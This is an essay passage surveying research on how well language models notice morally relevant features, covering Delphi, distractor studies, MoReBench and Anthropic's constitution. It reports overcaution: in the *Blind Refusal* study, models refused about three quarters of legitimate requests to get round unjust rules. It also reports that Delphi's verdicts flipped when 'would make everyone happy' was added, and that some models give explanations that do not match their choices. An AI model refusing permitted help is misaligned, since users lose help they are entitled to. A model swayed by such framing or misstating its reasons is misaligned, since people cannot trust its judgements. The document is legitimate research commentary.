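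Guarini thinks that a long list of conditions is more damaging when the conditions determine whether a feature counts as a reason than when they affect only the reason's strength. His pro tanto principles fix only a feature's valence, so the list of things that strengthen or weaken a reason can be any length. But if the list of enablers and disablers is too long to survey, we can say only that the feature sometimes counts against an act and sometimes doesn't, which is little help to anyone deciding what to do. He allows that a pro tanto principle might be true even then.

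Guarini ends up with a position between generalism and particularism. If a mathematical analysis of how a learner groups moral cases showed that some features tend strongly to count in one direction, and that nobody could learn to judge without such tendencies, generalists would be right that good judgement depends on something general. If, in addition, nobody could list all the conditions on these tendencies in ordinary language, particularists would also be right that we can't write it down as principles for people to use. Guarini doesn't claim that all this is true of human beings, and he sees no reason to believe it of the Moral Case Classifier.

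Dancy could accept the tendencies as default reasons, but according to Guarini he denies that any are necessary. Researchers could help settle this disagreement by varying how regular a network's training verdicts are and measuring how much irregularity it can handle before it stops judging new cases correctly.

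## How well language models notice what matters morally

Suppose that instead of asking Tom about her novel, Maya pastes her letter of resignation into a language model and asks it to make the tone more confident. She mentions that she has eight months of savings and that the one friend who has read the book keeps changing the subject. The model might only improve the tone, or it might also ask whether she wants an honest opinion of the book before she resigns.

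A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. Developers usually train it further to answer questions and follow instructions.

If the model's reply included a question about the book, it would have picked out something relevant that nobody had told it to look for. We could learn more by changing the message. If Maya adds that it is raining, the advice should stay the same. If she adds that she is dying and wants to spend her last months writing, the advice should change, because her small savings should no longer count against resigning. The model should also handle situations unlike those in its training text, because otherwise it may only be repeating what people have said about similar cases.

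Asking a model whether it is wrong to lie to a friend about her novel tests very little of its ability to notice what matters morally, because the question gives no details beyond the lie, the friend and the novel. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compares models with people on detailed real-life dilemmas. The models agreed with people when people agreed with each other, which is where a match is least informative. In contested cases, the models failed to reflect the range of human opinion and relied on a narrower set of values than people did.

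### Delphi

In 2021, Liwei Jiang and colleagues, mostly at the Allen Institute for AI, released a model called Delphi. They trained it on 1.7 million judgements about everyday situations, most of them from crowd workers, and gave it no moral principles. Delphi learned, for example, that helping a friend is good but helping a friend spread fake news isn't, which looks like the kind of reversal holists describe. Human raters accepted 92.1% of its verdicts on test cases, compared with 52.3% for GPT-3, a general language model without this training.

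People who tried Delphi's public demonstration soon found they could reverse some of its verdicts on terrible acts by adding that the act would make everyone happy. The model evidently responded to the cheerful phrase even when it made no moral difference. Other models of the time had similar problems. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) describes 2022 research on models that had "superhuman" scores on ethics datasets but made moral mistakes that people rarely make. The researchers could reverse these models' verdicts by rewording a case without changing anything morally important.

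In 2022, Kathleen Fraser and colleagues gave Delphi standard morality questionnaires to find out whether it had absorbed any general principles. Its answers were somewhat inconsistent, but they tended to reflect the principles of the demographic groups that had supplied the training judgements. Delphi therefore seems to have picked up some general moral tendencies from those groups, even though it learned only from cases.

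ClarifyDelphi (2023), by some of the same researchers as Delphi, asks a question about a situation before anyone judges it. Its training rewards questions whose possible answers would push the verdict in different directions. If someone says he lied to a friend, asking why is usually more useful than asking where. Its questions therefore target what holists call disablers and enablers, which Delphi could not ask about.

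### Relevant features among irrelevant details

*Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested the moral competence of language models. All but one asked the models for verdicts, and 52 compared the verdicts with a reference standard such as crowd workers' answers. Only three tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information. Nearly all used cases whose authors had already highlighted the relevant features, which Snoswell and colleagues compare to doing 99% of the work for the model. The one possible exception had models play text adventure games.

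Kilov and colleagues tried to test the missing part by comparing six models (GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3) with members of the public. Each had to list the morally relevant features of a case, weight them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion and say what other information would help. About 590 people then compared pairs of answers without knowing which came from models.

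The first experiment used 12 cases from published datasets. Four of the six models identified relevant features significantly better than the members of the public, and no model did significantly worse on any part of the task. For the second experiment, the researchers wrote 12 new cases, removed morally loaded words and buried the relevant features among irrelevant details. This time, no model was significantly better than the public at identifying relevant features, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 were significantly worse.

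The differences were modest. The statistical estimates imply that assessors would prefer GPT-4o's list of features to the human one about 58% of the time in the first experiment, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's about 41% of the time in the second. The researchers chose the best human answer to each case but used each model's first answer. This favoured people in both experiments, so it doesn't explain why the models did worse in the second. The second set of cases was new as well as noisy, and the models may have done well on the published cases partly because similar discussions were in their training text.

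The second experiment also included professional philosophers, who did no better than the public on any part of the task. Perhaps philosophical training doesn't help people notice what matters in everyday cases. Or perhaps the assessors couldn't recognise a better answer, which would also cast doubt on their judgements of the models.

### Moods, noise and long lists

Developers have since replaced all six of those models, and later studies give a more mixed picture. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short emotional stories before moral questions. The stories described things like a pleasant picnic or a foul smell and had no bearing on the questions. The idea came from psychological experiments in which people seemed more helpful near the smell of cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower.

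Unpleasant stories generally made models less likely to choose the right action for themselves and harsher about other people's actions. In the small model Llama 3.2, which has 3 billion parameters, the stories reduced the probability of the right choice by more than 30% on average, even in easy cases such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. But three of the four models were this small. The fourth, GPT-4.1, changed much less, and most of its verdicts about other people showed no significant shift. The models also had to choose between actions with a one-letter answer, so they could not reason first.

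Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, tested larger and newer models on the same stories, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They generated 1,000 cases and asked eight models to list every morally relevant feature of each. Then they asked again after adding an emotional story, an unrelated chat or irrelevant details to the case. Some of the details would have mattered in other circumstances but didn't in that case, which is the sort of distinction holists care about.

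A program converted the features into lists of numbers and measured the similarity between those from the clean and noisy cases. Identical meanings should score close to 1. Features from unrelated cases scored about 0.61 on average, while those from clean and noisy versions of the same case scored between 0.80 and 0.86, depending on the model. A very small model from 2024 often scored no higher than unrelated cases did, so the measure can detect at least some failures. The noise often changed how many features the larger models listed, but apparently not the general content of those features.

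The researchers point out that a model could pass this test by giving the same generic answer every time. The test checks only that a model's answer stays the same when nothing relevant has changed, so such a model would pass even though it would fail to notice that Maya was dying. The measure may also miss important changes. "She promised freely" and "she promised under threat" are similar sentences, but the difference determines whether the promise counts.

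Another dispute concerns MoReBench, a set of 1,000 dilemmas for which philosophers wrote detailed marking criteria. Yejin Choi, one of Delphi's authors, also worked on it, and it gives credit for considerations and reasoning rather than for matching a verdict. The best models covered only about 60% to 75% of what the philosophers wanted. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, object that the philosophers and the models had different tasks, because the philosophers wrote checklists while the models wrote ordinary answers. When models wrote checklists too, they covered far more of the philosophers' points:

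| Model | Coverage in a checklist | Coverage in an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |

This is good evidence that the models have the relevant moral knowledge, but weaker evidence that they can tell what matters most. Checklists from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, covered more than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Llama fell behind only when it had to write an answer, and so had to select. A long enough checklist will cover most of what a philosopher mentions, and this measure doesn't penalize including things that don't matter. Zhu and Lazar also report that the models' checklists contained more than twice as many distinctive points as the philosophers'. Some of these may be things the philosophers missed, but someone who told Maya twenty things to think about might still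 have failed to see which one was urgent.

Zhu and Lazar reply that leaving a point out of an ordinary answer doesn't show that a model is incompetent, since no good answer includes everything. That is fair, but it means neither column measures salience very well. All of these tests also tell the model that the question is a moral one, and most ask it to look for relevant features. John, who didn't notice the tired passenger on the subway, might have done quite well if asked to list what mattered in a description of the carriage.

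### Rules that don't deserve obedience

*Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) comes closer to testing whether a model can tell that a reason has lost its force. A rule against something is usually a reason not to do it. But that reason can lose its force if the rule's maker had no authority to make it, the rule is absurd, officials apply it unfairly, or an emergency justifies breaking an otherwise good rule. The researchers generated 1,290 requests for help with breaking rules. In most of them, something like this undermined the rule. For example, a user might want to get round a housing policy that discriminates against families. In the rest, which served as controls, the rule was just and properly applied.

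The researchers sent the requests to 18 model versions from seven families, including Claude 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 and Grok 4. The models gave usable help in 24.6% of the cases in which the rule didn't deserve compliance and in 4.2% of the control cases. So they responded to the difference, but they refused or avoided about three quarters of the requests that the researchers thought they should help with. Some of those requests called for knowledge that other people could use to do harm, but the models also failed to help in 59.6% of the cases without this problem.

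Models that helped more often weren't necessarily better at telling bad rules from good ones. Grok 4 helped in 58.0% of the cases with a bad rule but also in 33.5% of the control cases, where the rule was good. Versions of GPT-5.4 helped in between 7.7% and 10.8% of the cases with a bad rule. Claude and Gemini distinguished best between the two kinds of case, though no model came close to helping in most of the bad-rule cases while helping in few of the control cases. These companies have all released newer models since, and the results may not hold for them.

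In 57.5% of the cases with a bad rule, the model discussed whether the rule should be followed, and more than half of the refusals included such a discussion. Another language model graded the responses, and human reviewers found that it was too quick to count a response as discussing this, so the real proportions are probably lower. Still, many models seem to have recognised what was wrong with the rule and refused anyway, like Blum's shy passenger, who notices that someone needs a seat but doesn't get up.

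Pattison and colleagues treat these refusals as moral failures. This is convincing when a rule is obviously absurd, but less so when the injustice depends on the user's story. A model that hears only from a tenant can't check whether the landlord changed the rules retroactively, and a careful human adviser might hesitate too. The researchers stipulated that the story was true and kept only cases in which a reasonable person would see the injustice at once. But a person can see that a rule would be unjust if the story were true without knowing whether it is.

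### Competence and imitation

Kilov and colleagues explain that a model that predicts moral verdicts may not be good at moral reasoning, just as a person could learn to predict how most people answer arithmetic questions, including their common mistakes, without being any good at arithmetic. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) summarises a related distinction from Haas and colleagues (2026) between moral performance, which is producing acceptable answers, and moral competence, which is the capacity to produce them for the right reasons. A model might imitate the surface of moral reasoning without any stable commitments behind it, which Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem.

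If a model's stated reasons produced its verdict, changing the facts behind those reasons should usually change the verdict. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers and found none that investigated whether models' justifications were the basis of their verdicts.

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) offers some evidence that models' moral explanations can fail to reflect how they choose. It classifies the explanations of 13 models using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development, which run from fear of punishment through conformity to general ethical principles. Nearly all the explanations used the language of the two highest stages, regardless of the dilemma or the model's size. In some models, the explanation didn't fit the choice. The study calls this "moral ventriloquism" and suggests that models learn it in training, though the evidence for this is only correlational.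 Particularists have a further reason to discount the high scores, since they don't accept that citing universal principles is a sign of maturity.

Another way to detect imitation is to compare many of a model's choices. Lazar, in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, describes an experiment with 100 "ladders", each made of seven statements that differ in the amount of one important feature, such as the number of lives saved. The researchers paired each statement with 30 unrelated ones. A model that prefers saving ten lives to saving five should also choose saving ten at least as often when each is paired with the same alternative. The best models scored between 70% and 80% for this kind of coherence, while a model without the later stages of training scored 10%.

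The models were more coherent about subjects that developers probably cover in training than about other subjects. Lazar suspects that training gives a model a fairly consistent character near the training examples, and that this consistency breaks down further away, but he and his colleagues haven't tested this yet. If he is right, good results on familiar dilemmas would be weak evidence of how a model would judge unfamiliar ones. People may have the same weakness, as Leibowitz's Wendy did in a radically alien culture.

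Lazar co-authored many of the studies discussed here, some with pessimistic results and some with optimistic ones. He now thinks that models reason about individual written cases roughly as well as experts do, or soon could. This seems plausible when someone gives the model a case and asks for an analysis. But similar results from researchers who use different methods would be reassuring.

### Rules and judgement in training

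Companies that build language models have to decide how much to rely on rules and how much to train the models' judgement. Anthropic, which makes Claude, says in *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, that it generally prefers "cultivating good values and judgment" to strict rules and decision procedures. It argues, as Dancy might, that rules can't anticipate every situation and can defeat their purpose when followed rigidly, whereas judgement can adapt to new situations and weigh competing considerations.

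The company also accepts much of what generalists say about the drawbacks of judgement. Rules are more predictable and transparent, and it is easier to tell whether someone has broken them. It therefore thinks clear rules make most sense when mistakes would do serious harm, when a model's judgement may be unreliable, or when other people could exploit the model's flexibility. In that last case the special pleading comes from users, who can invent reasons why their case is an exception when they want a model to do something wrong. The constitution therefore keeps a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping people make biological weapons.

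Anthropic says that its previous constitution was a list of standalone principles, and that it now wants to explain to the model why it should behave in certain ways, so that the model can apply broad principles in new situations instead of following specific rules mechanically. This approach still relies on principles, so it isn't particularism. It is closer to Väyrynen's hedged principles, which state the basis of a rule so that a person can work out where the rule stops applying. A particularist might say that nobody acquires good judgement by reading about it, but Anthropic also uses the new constitution in training.

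Lazar gives a practical version of the argument that morality can't be codified. As models become able to act in more kinds of situation, the possible combinations multiply, and nobody can write rules that cover them all. Any instructions will therefore be incomplete and need interpretation. A generalist can agree with all of this, as long as the interpreter may rely on principles.

It is hard to tell which approach works better. Lazar suspects that Claude did relatively well on the requests to break bad rules because Anthropic emphasizes open-ended reasoning, and he blames OpenAI's written instructions for GPT-5.4's performance. But Gemini also did well, and Google hasn't published its methods. Lazar's impression is that Google emphasizes this sort of competence less than Anthropic does. The models also differ in many other ways, so comparing companies can't isolate the effect of a constitution.

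### Descriptions that somebody has already selected

When Blum describes the subway car, he mentions the woman's two full shopping bags but not the advertisements, the colour of the seats or what the other passengers are reading. A model that reads his description and concludes that someone should offer her a seat has relied on Blum's judgment about which details matter. This is a serious objection to most of the evidence so far, since even the noisy cases began as short texts about a moral problem.

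The objection also applies to training. A model learns from text by people who had already noticed something worth writing down. John doesn't notice the woman, so he doesn't write about her, and Joan may never mention what she saw either. Training text may therefore contain many descriptions of people in trouble but few records of what it is like to notice such a person in an ordinary crowded scene.

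However, people learn from selected descriptions too. Parents point things out to their children, and Nussbaum thinks that novels teach readers to notice subtleties because the novelist has chosen every detail. If selected descriptions improve human perception, training a model on them doesn't show that it can't perceive what matters morally. The question is whether the model can use what it has learned when nobody has selected the details for it.

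Images provide a partial test, because a photograph includes many things its subject would never mention. Only five of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed used anything other than text. One of them, EgoNormia (2025), showed models scenes from first-person video and asked what a person should do. The models did far worse than people. Lazar objects that the multiple-choice questions assume a single right answer in situations that are often ambiguous. His group labelled 190 video clips of its own and asked models to write a full analysis. It has no human results for comparison, and he doesn't claim to have settled how well models do.

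Video is still partly selected, because somebody pointed the camera and the researchers cut the clip around a moment when something happened. Snoswell and colleagues therefore recommend testing models on the raw information available to agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps by using software or controlling a machine. Suppose Theresa, Blum's department head, has an agent that arranges her staff's shifts. While looking for a free Thursday, it comes across a message in which Julio says he can no longer stand for more than an hour, but nobody has told it that this is the important message among four thousand.

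An agent that changed the shifts, or told Theresa about the problem, would answer the objection much better than any result on written cases. It would also avoid a limitation of the studies that ask for a list of relevant features, since its instructions were only about shifts. Lazar suggests building such a test from the records of real agents. People would identify what mattered in each record, then check whether a model working alone finds it too. People would still decide what mattered, but they wouldn't choose what the model gets to see.

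### Sensitivity without concern

Even if the agent noticed Julio's message, it might not care about Julio. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) holds that if moral competence requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, current models lack it. It treats how well models use morally relevant information as a separate question. Anthropic aims to give its models good values, by which it means "genuine care and ethical motivation", but that aim isn't evidence that it has succeeded.

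Accounts of moral perception differ on whether sensitivity without concern counts as seeing. McDowell holds that a kind person's sensitivity to what a situation requires fully explains why she acts. On his view, a model that described Julio's pain accurately but didn't change his shifts wouldn't see the situation as a kind person does. When people fail in this way, McDowell says, a competing desire clouds their view. It is unclear whether anything in a model plays that role, though training that rewards refusal might affect its behaviour similarly.

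Blum distinguishes between noticing someone's discomfort, treating it as a reason to help, and acting on that reason. On his account, a model could be good at the first step without being good at the others. Werner's character Pathos is a human example. He recognises the cat's pain but feels none of Norma's horror, which is why Werner thinks he doesn't perceive the badness of what he sees. Väyrynen thinks Norma makes a trained judgement, so he has less reason to deny that a model could make the same one. But he would presumably say that her judgement draws on emotional habits that a model may lack.

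For many purposes, it may not matter whether a model cares about the people involved. If it asks Maya whether anyone has given her an honest opinion of her book, the question is useful to her either way. But concern also affects where people look. Joan wasn't carrying out a task when she noticed the woman with the shopping bags, and Murdoch's M looked again at her daughter-in-law because she wanted to be fair to her. A model without concern would need training that directs its attention just as widely, including to people who have nothing to do with its instructions. Tests in which a model is given a case and asked what matters can't show whether training has done this.
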